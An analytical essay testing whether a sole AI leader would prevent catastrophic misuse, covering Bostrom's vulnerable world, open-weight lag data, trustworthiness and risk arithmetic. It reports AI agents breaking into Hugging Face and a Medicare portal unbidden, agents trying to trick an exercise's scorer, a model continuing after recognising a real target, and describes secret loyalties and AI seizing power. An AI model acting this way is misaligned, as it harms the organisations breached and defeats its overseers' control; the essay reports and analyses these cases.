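# Whether a single AI leader's protection against misuse requires a trustworthy leader

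## The argument that one AI leader would prevent misuse

An open question in AI governance is how many organisations should have the most capable AI systems. Some people want many, so that each can check the others. Others would prefer a single leader, meaning an AI developer, whether a company or a state project, so far ahead that no rival can match or stop its systems. They expect AI to make enormous attacks easy, and they reason that a tool has fewer possible misusers if one organisation holds it than if thousands do.

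The argument concerns catastrophic misuse, which means people deliberately using AI to cause mass death or seize power illegitimately. This definition excludes accidents and AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them.

### The premises and the gap in them

The argument has five steps.

1. Advanced AI will put the means of mass harm within reach of whoever holds it.
2. If many people or groups hold it, some of them will use it for mass harm.
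3. Defence cannot keep up with such attacks.
4. One leader can keep the capability from everyone else.
5. Therefore one leader prevents catastrophic misuse.

Fully possessing an AI system means having its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model on their own machines. Someone who only uses a model through its developer's website has much less control, because the developer can monitor their use, refuse their requests and cut off their access.

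Proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors, by release, theft or independent development. Z.ai, another Chinese company, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February without publishing the weights. So four months after Anthropic released a model with this ability under its own controls, anyone could download one with similar ability.

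A technology is offence-dominant when attacking with it costs much less than defending against it. Suppose five people could spend a year making a germ that would spread around the world from a single release. Protecting people would take vaccines, masks or quarantine in every country, which would cost many thousands of times as much as the attack.

Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, step 5 does not follow. Let H be the set of actors who hold the capability and W the set of actors who would use it for mass harm. Misuse happens when the two sets overlap. With thousands of members in H, some overlap is close to certain, and that is the point of step 2. A sole leader L shrinks H to the single member L. The overlap is then empty only if L is not in W, and none of the four premises rules that out. Step 2 is about crowds and has no bearing on one particular holder. Step 3 makes the omission worse,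 since people who cannot defend themselves against a small group with this technology cannot defend themselves against the leader either. The argument therefore needs a further premise, which its supporters usually leave unstated:

4a. The leader will not itself commit catastrophic misuse.

There are two ways to support 4a, by arguing that the leader would not want to misuse its AI or that somebody would prevent it from doing so. The second argument is harder to make because, by definition, no rival can stop the leader, so any restraint would have to come from somewhere else.

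### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Much of the thinking behind steps 1 and 2 goes back to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

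Bostrom illustrates the idea with the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city, and with so many people able to do it, hundreds of cities would probably have been destroyed.

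The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features:

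- States lack the surveillance and policing to stop individuals and small groups reliably.
- No dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One can accept the hypothesis without accepting his remedies of far stronger policing and global governance. Applying it to AI requires the extra assumption that a capable enough system would help its holder find and build other weapons. If so, the spread of one AI system could have the same effect as several black balls.

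Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The number needed to cause a disaster depends on the weapon. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year. But if the same effort could produce a germ that killed billions from one release, civilisation would probably end within a few years, because one success would be enough.

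For the same reason, Bostrom expects little from efforts to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. One way to reach such a figure is to suppose that a disaster requires somewhere between one ten-thousandth of the destroyers who exist and all of them, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the number who exist then averts only the disasters that require more than half the original number. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, and 0.3 divided by 4 is 7.5 per cent. Taking the means of destruction away from nearly everyone looks far more effective than improving their characters, and a sole leader promises to take those means away.

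The residual may grow under such a leader, however. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about what turns people into would-be destroyers, and proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of them. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution has destroyed her family. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. But if the effect is real, a leader that used harsh rule to keep dangerous AI from everyone else would increase the number of people who want it for the worst purposes, which would make any leak more dangerous.

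Bostrom also describes a second kind of vulnerability, which applies better to a single AI leader than to a large number of actors. In a Type-2a case, only a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation, and they have incentives to do it. His example is a nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. Having a handful of actors able to launch such a strike is alarming when ordinary motives, such as fear of the other side, could lead them to do it. There would be little cause for alarm if only one actor in a million would ever strike.

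How much premise 4a has to establish depends on that distinction. If the only misuse were destruction for its own sake, a leader picked almost at random would very probably be safe, since so few people want that. But catastrophic misuse includes the illegitimate seizure of power, and plenty of people who would never release a plague want power. Reducing thousands of holders to one therefore removes the danger that someone among them has a rare motive, but the remaining holder could still have a common one, such as wanting power.

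### Whether defence can keep up

Step 3 is the most openly disputed. Its opponents argue that broad access to capable AI strengthens defence, because defenders can use the same systems as attackers to find and repair weaknesses.

Their best recent example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into its systems. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Hugging Face asked closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, for help, but the models refused because of their safety restrictions. The company then used GLM, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes from this that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight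 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026).

The best reply is that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web quotes against Delangue, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. For an October 2026 report in *Open-weight models*, researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. Such fixes reveal where the flaws are. The model used them to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. An attacker could therefore exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, before the fixes reached users.

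The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need capable models, but much weaker evidence that everybody should have them. A developer could give hospitals and software companies access to a model before attackers get it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. But defenders who rely on early access depend on the developer's willingness to help. Hugging Face had an alternative when the closed models refused, but it would have had none in a world with one leader.

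Software is also a favourable case for defence, because a repair can be copied with almost no effort, whereas a vaccine needs factories and people to inject it. Bostrom allows that for some technologies attackers may keep the advantage even when all possible defences exist, and the case for a single leader needs only one such technology. @IT reports the objection that biological and nuclear weapons face much higher practical barriers than software attacks do. The evidence for steps 1 and 3 therefore comes from different fields. AI has made attacks easy in software, where defenders can also move fast, while the fear of hopeless defence rests mostly on biology, where an attacker still has a lot of practical laboratory work to do. The argument needs a weapon that is both easy to use and hopeless to defend against. AI may well make such a weapon possible, but easy attacks on browsers do not show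 that it has.

### How far the world is from having one leader

No developer in 2026 comes close to meeting the definition of a leader. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, four American companies were within about four points of each other on this index, and the best open-weight model was a few points behind.

| Developer | Model | Score | Uncertainty range |
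|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot AI (open weights) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

All five ranges overlap, so even the order is uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports similar results on a separate index, with OpenAI at 60, Google and Anthropic at 57, and the best open-weight models at 54.

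The gap in time is more useful here than the gap in points, because it shows how long a developer could keep a capability scarce merely by withholding its weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with its October 2025 estimate of about three. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete, Tom's Hardware reported. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

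The newest figures come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who scores every model on one frozen version of an index to keep the scores comparable. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, reports that as of 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. On the day of its release, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old. Most other open-weight models in his series were two to six months behind at release.

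The lag seems somewhat longer in hacking ability, which matters more for misuse than general ability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on that network. The gap had narrowed from six to ten months, where it stood through most of 2025 for open-weight models. It may since have stopped narrowing, because Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, though it used its own tests and the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

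However, most people who download the largest open-weight models cannot run them. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. Nearly all these comparisons also involve released models, so a developer could be further ahead in private than public scores show.

Even so, lags this short make step 4 hard to defend. A developer that guarded its weights perfectly would keep a capability scarce only for months, until others built it too and some of them gave it away. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, twelve times as long as a four-month lag. Spies helped the Soviet Union end it, but Bostrom notes that the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them. To keep dangerous AI to itself permanently, a leader would have to pull much further ahead than anyone is now, or stop the others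 from building it.

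## What counts as misuse by the leader, and what makes a leader trustworthy

Testing premise 4a, that the leader will not itself commit catastrophic misuse, requires knowing what would make it false. A sole leader could do harm in at least five ways, not all of which count as misuse.

| Kind of harm | Example | Is it catastrophic misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction | The leadership uses its AI to design and release a plague | Yes |
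| Illegitimate seizure of power | The head of the project uses it to overthrow the government | Yes |
| Oppressive enforcement | The leader reads everyone's messages to find people who are building AI | Only if it causes mass death or serves to seize power |
| Misuse by an insider | An engineer uses the AI for a massacre, against orders | Yes |
| Harm that nobody ordered | AI agents break into a hospital's computers while working on another task | No |

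### Where misuse begins and ends

A seizure of power is illegitimate when it bypasses the procedures by which the people subject to that power could grant it, contest it or take it back. For example, a president who wins fairly and then uses AI to make sure that no opponent can ever win again has seized power illegitimately, but a politician who wins an election after using AI to write better speeches has not.

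A leader could misuse AI without having murderous intentions or even a plan to take over. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the most plausible person to seize power is someone who at first wants much more moderate power. The possible motives they list include personal aggrandisement, ideology, and the belief that failing to seize power would lead to a global catastrophe or extreme misuse of AI. They don't say how many people would act on such motives.

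The last motive is awkward for supporters of a single leader because it closely resembles their own argument. A developer convinced that the world will end unless one organisation controls AI has a reason to take control by any means that works.

Enforcement is the monitoring and coercion the leader uses to keep others from acquiring dangerous AI. Harsh enforcement isn't necessarily catastrophic misuse, but it would still be a drawback of having a leader for the people living under it. Enforcement becomes misuse when the leader turns it on journalists, judges or political opponents so that it can't be removed from power. Outsiders may find this change hard to notice because the same system can detect both hidden AI projects and secret opposition meetings.

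Leader risk, the chance that the leader itself commits catastrophic misuse, includes misuse by an insider. This holds even if the organisation's board had forbidden the misuse, because the harm to the victims is the same. In the argument for one leader, the leader is a single holder of the technology, but a real leader would be an organisation with hundreds or thousands of members. Any member who can use the AI unsupervised is in effect another holder.

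Harm that nobody ordered is not misuse, because no person intended it. But the two can occur together. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup whose leaders wrongly believe their AI systems are loyal to them. The coup might succeed until the systems seized power for themselves.

### The four parts of trustworthiness

A trustworthy leader would not misuse its AI even if it could do so unpunished, and it can stop its own members from misusing it. To be trustworthy, a leader must have good intentions, keep them once it is powerful, and control its members. Anyone relying on the leader for protection also needs it to secure its AI against theft. A leader that lacks only one of these four can still fail.

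Suppose a general runs a state AI project. His staff do nothing without his approval, nobody has ever stolen a file from him, and for thirty years he has had the same aim, to put his own party in power permanently. Because his intentions are bad, his other strengths make him more dangerous. No one will leak his plan, and he will not change his mind.

A foundation could have directors who want only to cure diseases, never waver from that aim, and guard their model perfectly against outsiders, and still be untrustworthy because it doesn't control its own members. Suppose four of its engineers can run the model without anyone seeing what they ask it to do, and one of them wants to kill as many people as possible.

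Command has to cover the people at the top as well, and it doesn't cover the chief executive if everybody simply obeys them. Davidson and colleagues warn that a chief executive could, without any other human knowing, direct an AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. They recommend information security that holds even against senior executives.

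A company with kind, steady leaders and well-supervised staff could still keep its model weights on servers that a foreign intelligence service can break into. The thief would then commit the misuse, so premise 4a would still hold, but step 4, that one leader can keep the capability from everyone else, would fail. The public would still lose its protection. Good intentions do not prevent carelessness. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files publicly accessible in March 2026 and, five days later, accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. Nobody stole anything and no weights got out, so these incidents are only weak evidence about how well the company guards its most valuable files.

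Constancy is the hardest part of trustworthiness to judge in advance. Suppose a founder has good intentions, a well-run company and excellent security on the day it pulls ahead. Ten years later, used to getting his way, he decides it is too dangerous to let voters choose the government. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might only contemplate seizing power once they have a clear opportunity. If so, a promise made beforehand reveals little, perhaps even to the person making it. Leadership can also change hands when a founder dies, a board sells the company, or a state project passes to whoever wins the next election.

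This problem grows with time, because the leader has to stay good for as long as the dangerous technology exists. Suppose the leadership has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad each year, independent of other years. The chance that it turns bad at some point in fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows that a leadership can look very safe in any given year and still pose a large risk over a lifetime.

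### Trustworthy, trusted and constrained

Whether people trust a leader is a fact about those people, so a leader could win everyone's trust without deserving it. People trust a successful fraudster, for example, and they may distrust an honest government.

Others' power to detect and stop a constrained leader keeps it from misuse, whatever its intentions. Similarly, if one shopkeeper is honest and another would cheat without inspections, both give the right change as long as the inspector keeps coming, and a customer cannot tell which one is honest.

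The same difficulty affects any judgement of today's AI companies. Rivals, customers, courts and governments all constrain them, so their good behaviour may come from honesty or from constraint. A company that became the sole leader would be free of rivals at once, and perhaps of the other constraints later. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though they think nobody could act alone to remove some of them, such as government oversight. A long record of good conduct under constraint is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave without constraint. Cases in which a company could have gained from misuse that nobody would discover would be more informative, but outsiders rarely learn of them.

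### AI agents that attacked without orders

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers during internal work. These incidents are useful for testing the distinction between misuse and harm that nobody ordered.

The July attack on Hugging Face began in an exercise that measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". At OpenAI's request, researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied what the agents wrote while they worked. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that the researchers concluded the agents'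 main aim was to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI had little control over events. One of its teams saw some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini writes that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

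Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models entered the systems of real organisations. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own" and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). That judgement fits some of the runs better than others. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real but did not stop for that reason. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

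In the third case, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later, and the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, after another 29 days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

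None of this was catastrophic misuse. Nobody died or seized power, and the available evidence suggests that no person ordered the break-ins. But the break-ins do suggest that the companies don't fully control their own systems, and a leader needs that control as much as it needs control over its staff. A developer that has seen its agents break into other people's computers and keeps running them without better controls would also be reckless, because it would be knowingly accepting the risk of another break-in, even without intending one. That falls short of deliberate misuse, but it would be a good reason not to rely on the developer.

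It can also be hard to tell an accident from an attack. The break-in would have looked much the same to Hugging Face if an executive had ordered it. The outside researchers had good evidence in about 1,300 records of the agents' work, but OpenAI supplied the records and confined the review to one week in July. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report omits the specific instructions its staff gave the agents. Nothing suggests that those instructions included an order to attack Hugging Face, but they would be the most direct evidence of what people had asked the agents to do.

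Outsiders might not have known there was anything to investigate. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said others might do intentionally what OpenAI's agents had done by accident, something OpenAI was "not going to do". A sole leader that ordered such an attack could therefore hope nobody would notice, and could blame its agents if somebody did.

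### Military uses that a developer refuses

In the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, the intentions were plain, but the two sides disagreed about which uses of Claude were acceptable. The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It later sought to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

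The department's spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". This claim to authority is a serious argument, since Americans can vote out their government but not Anthropic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stressed how widely the military already used Claude. He accepted that military decisions belong to the department, but argued that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values. He thought a use could be lawful but wrong. One of his examples, in Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*, is that the government can buy information about ordinary Americans.

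On 27 February and 3 March 2026 the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against these measures in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

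The courts differed partly because the two statutes treat intent differently. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case required a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court read the other statute as covering any supplier whose product might fail the military when needed, regardless of the supplier's intentions. The court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break its terms of use. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

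Both disputed uses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, would make a seizure of power easier, because a government that can watch all its opponents and fight without soldiers needs far fewer people to cooperate. Neither use is catastrophic misuse by itself, since surveillance does not kill people or overthrow governments, and an army could use autonomous weapons in an ordinary war.

The dispute is more useful for showing whose trustworthiness matters. Both sides had alternatives. Lin pointed out that the department "could just stop using Claude", and it could have bought from another company. With a sole leader, there would be no other supplier. If the leader were a company that could refuse its government, a private board would have the final say on national defence. If the government could compel the company, the board's good intentions would give no protection, and the government would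 have to be trustworthy. Premise 4a therefore has to hold for whoever has final authority over the AI, which may not be the organisation that built it.

### Attacks that are lawful at home

Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered Americans. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and Anthropic listed cyber operations among the military work it was proud of. A country can break into a foreign ministry's computers legally under its own laws, even if the ministry's country considers it a crime.

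Ordinary spying is far from catastrophic misuse. But suppose the leader is a state project, and its parliament votes to disable every other country's armed forces and govern their people from then on. This conquest would be misuse under the test of legitimacy given earlier, because the test concerns the people subject to the power, and the conquered had no say. It would not be misuse if the law of the leader's own country settled what was legitimate. Deliberately causing mass death with AI is catastrophic misuse even in a war that the leader's parliament has approved.

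This test allows self-defence, because stopping an attack is different from ruling the attackers. A country can disable an aggressor's missiles without the consent of the aggressor's voters. Enforcement abroad is a harder case, because a leader may have to stop people in other countries from building dangerous AI to keep it to itself. Destroying one laboratory would be an act of force but hardly a seizure of power. A permanent right to inspect every country and punish any that disobeyed would be a form of rule. It would be illegitimate unless those countries had agreed to it and could withdraw, so a leader could commit misuse even while doing exactly what its supporters wanted.

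### Who decides what counts as misuse

At present several parties share this decision, with developers writing terms of use, legislatures passing laws, and courts settling disputes. The arrangement has gaps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complains in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress has passed no adequate safeguards against mass surveillance and has left the public dependent on "the whims of private companies".

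Courts are also reluctant to overrule a government that appeals to national security. Steptoe reports that the appeals court would resolve legal ambiguities in the government's favour for that reason. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the same court, which in April was already unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A sole leader could always make that appeal, since its whole purpose would be to prevent a catastrophe.

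The leader's compliance with rules it wrote itself would mean little. Suppose its AI had to refuse any request to help someone seize power illegitimately. The leader could keep that rule but add that emergency measures by its own board were always legitimate. The AI would then help the board with such measures while still refusing everyone else. A definition of misuse is useful for judging the leader only if the leader cannot change it alone.

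Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on such rules now, including one that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to accept strong protections as long as they don't know who will end up with the most power. That reason weakens as one developer pulls ahead, because a company that expects to win gives up more by agreeing and needs less protection from the others. The top American companies were close enough in May 2026 that none of them could be confident of winning.

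## How much misuse risk remains when only the leader has the technology

Nobody can be certain that a real organisation would never misuse its AI, so confidence in premise 4a will always be a matter of degree. People therefore need to know how much leader risk they could accept and still be better off with a leader than without one. The answer depends on what they mean by protection.

### Two readings of the claim

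If protection means that no catastrophic misuse happens at all, then by definition it requires a leader that commits none. If one person owns the only gun in a town and never lends it, nobody gets shot unless the owner shoots them. The same is true of anything with a single holder, so we learn nothing about AI from it, and no evidence could count against it. This definition also doesn't help anyone choose between one leader and many holders, because neither arrangement can guarantee zero misuse.

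Protection could also mean less misuse than there would otherwise have been. By that standard, how safe the leader has to be depends on how dangerous the alternative would be.

Both sides can confuse the two meanings. Step 5 of the argument is that one leader prevents misuse, but the reasoning behind it, that fewer holders means fewer misusers, supports only the claim that one leader would mean less misuse than many holders. A critic who points out that the leader might misuse its AI refutes the claim of zero misuse, but doesn't show that many holders would be safer.

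### The comparison in numbers

Suppose n actors hold the technology, and actor i has a probability qᵢ of committing catastrophic misuse in a given year. That actor avoids misuse with probability 1 − qᵢ. If the actors' risks are independent, multiplying these numbers gives the chance that everybody avoids it. The chance that at least one actor commits misuse is therefore:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

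Now suppose actor 1 becomes the leader. Its yearly risk changes from q₁ to the leader risk, q_L, which may be higher because it no longer has rivals to restrain it. Enforcement reduces everyone else's risk but may not remove it. Let e be the share that enforcement fails to remove, so that e is 0 if enforcement is perfect and 1 if it is useless. The yearly risk is now:

1 − (1 − q_L)(1 − e·q₂)…(1 − e·qₙ)

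As an illustration, if twenty actors each pose a 1 per cent yearly risk of misuse, the total yearly risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent. If one of them becomes the leader, with a risk of 2 per cent, and cuts the risk from each of the other nineteen to 0.1 per cent, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.999¹⁹, or about 3.8 per cent. The total risk falls by almost four-fifths even though the leader's own risk doubles.

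The break-even leader risk, at which the two formulas are equal, is about 16.6 per cent a year in this case. Above that, the world would be better off without a leader. Nobody would call an organisation trustworthy if it had a one-in-six chance each year of committing mass murder or seizing power, but it would be no more dangerous than the twenty holders together. So on the comparative reading, protection doesn't strictly require a trustworthy leader.

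When the risks are small, the break-even point is roughly the leader's own former risk plus the risk from others that it removes. The leader's risk can therefore rise only slightly before reaching that point if there are few others, if they aren't very dangerous, or if enforcement works badly.

| Actors at 1% each | Leader risk | Share of others' risk remaining (e) | Yearly risk without a leader | Yearly risk with the leader | Break-even leader risk |
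|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 18.2% | 3.8% | 16.6% |
| 20 | 2% | 50% | 18.2% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 2% | 100% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

If only three actors would otherwise have the technology, restricting it to a leader with a 3 per cent chance of misusing it would not reduce the risk. Even with perfect enforcement, the leader's own 3 per cent would remain, which is about the same as the risk from all three actors together. This case matters because, without a single leader, the technology might still be limited to a few developers if they guarded their weights and watched their users. If open-weight models reached the same level a few months later, as recent lags suggest, many more actors would have it.

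The independence assumption favours a single leader. It means that misuse by one actor does not change the chance of misuse by another, but a war between great powers could tempt several governments at once. In the extreme case, all twenty actors would misuse their AI in the same years and at no other time. The yearly risk without a leader would then be 1 per cent instead of 18.2, and a leader with a 2 per cent risk would double it. Independence puts the risk from the twenty actors close to its maximum, because no pattern of overlap could raise the total above 20 per cent.

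The actors may also differ in how much risk they pose. Suppose one has a risk of 10 per cent and the other nineteen have 0.1 per cent each, for a combined risk of 11.7 per cent. If the dangerous actor becomes the leader and removes nine-tenths of the others' risk, the combined risk falls only to 10.2 per cent. If one of the safer actors leads and makes the same reduction, it falls to 3.2 per cent, even if the leader's own risk rises to 2 per cent. Supporters of a single leader therefore have to consider who is likely to win, which could well be the actor least willing to slow down for safety.

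### When the leader's misuse would be worse

These totals treat every catastrophe as equally bad, but misuse by a sole leader could be worse because no rival could stop it partway or reverse it afterwards. If one of twenty holders carries out a massacre, the other nineteen can help the victims and punish the culprit, whereas a sole leader that seizes power could rule for generations.

Suppose misuse by the leader counts as ten times as bad as misuse by anyone else. In the example with twenty actors, the leader contributes 10 × 0.02, or 0.20, to the expected harm and the others add about 0.02, for a total of about 0.22. Without a leader, the total is 0.18, so having a leader is now worse, even though it cuts the risk of misuse by almost four-fifths. Having a leader becomes worse once its misuse counts as about eight times as bad. At ten times, the break-even leader risk is about 1.6 per cent,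 a tenth of what it was before.

The right weight depends partly on value judgements. A bloodless takeover by fairly mild rulers might be less bad than a plague that kills a hundred million people, while a cruel dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might be far worse. Someone who thinks the leader would mostly be tempted by the milder kind of takeover could reasonably use a weight below one.

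### What a yearly risk becomes over fifty years

If the risk of misuse by the leader is 2 per cent a year, the risk over fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, unless the leader's institutions improve or decay during that time.

The risk from imperfect enforcement adds up in the same way. Even if the leader were perfectly trustworthy, nineteen other actors, each with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of causing a catastrophe, would have a 61 per cent chance of causing at least one in fifty years. Adding the leader's annual risk of 2 per cent raises that chance to about 86 per cent. Without a leader, a catastrophe within fifty years would be almost certain.

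In this example, the leader mostly delays disaster, raising the average wait for the first catastrophe from about five and a half years to 26. The extra twenty years could be extremely valuable if people spent them developing vaccines, detectors and other defences. But to keep the fifty-year risk below 10 per cent, the combined yearly risk from the leader and everyone else would have to be no more than about 0.2 per cent. Lasting protection therefore requires a leader that comes much closer to never misusing its AI than the one-year comparison suggests.

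### Expert estimates of the risks

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to estimate them. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

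| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | 95% interval | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |

It is tempting to treat the figure for power centralisation as the leader's risk and one of the other two as everyone else's. The leader would then look slightly safer than the crowd. But the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be the other way round, and the categories don't match the terms in the formulas:

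- Dangerous capabilities include harm from accidents and from AI systems that act against people's wishes, as well as deliberate misuse.
- Weapons and cyberattacks include attacks by states, one of which might be the leader.
- Power centralisation includes unequal sharing of AI's benefits, which can happen without anyone seizing power.

The experts were also judging a world with several competing developers, so their 18 per cent is not an estimate of what a sole leader would do.

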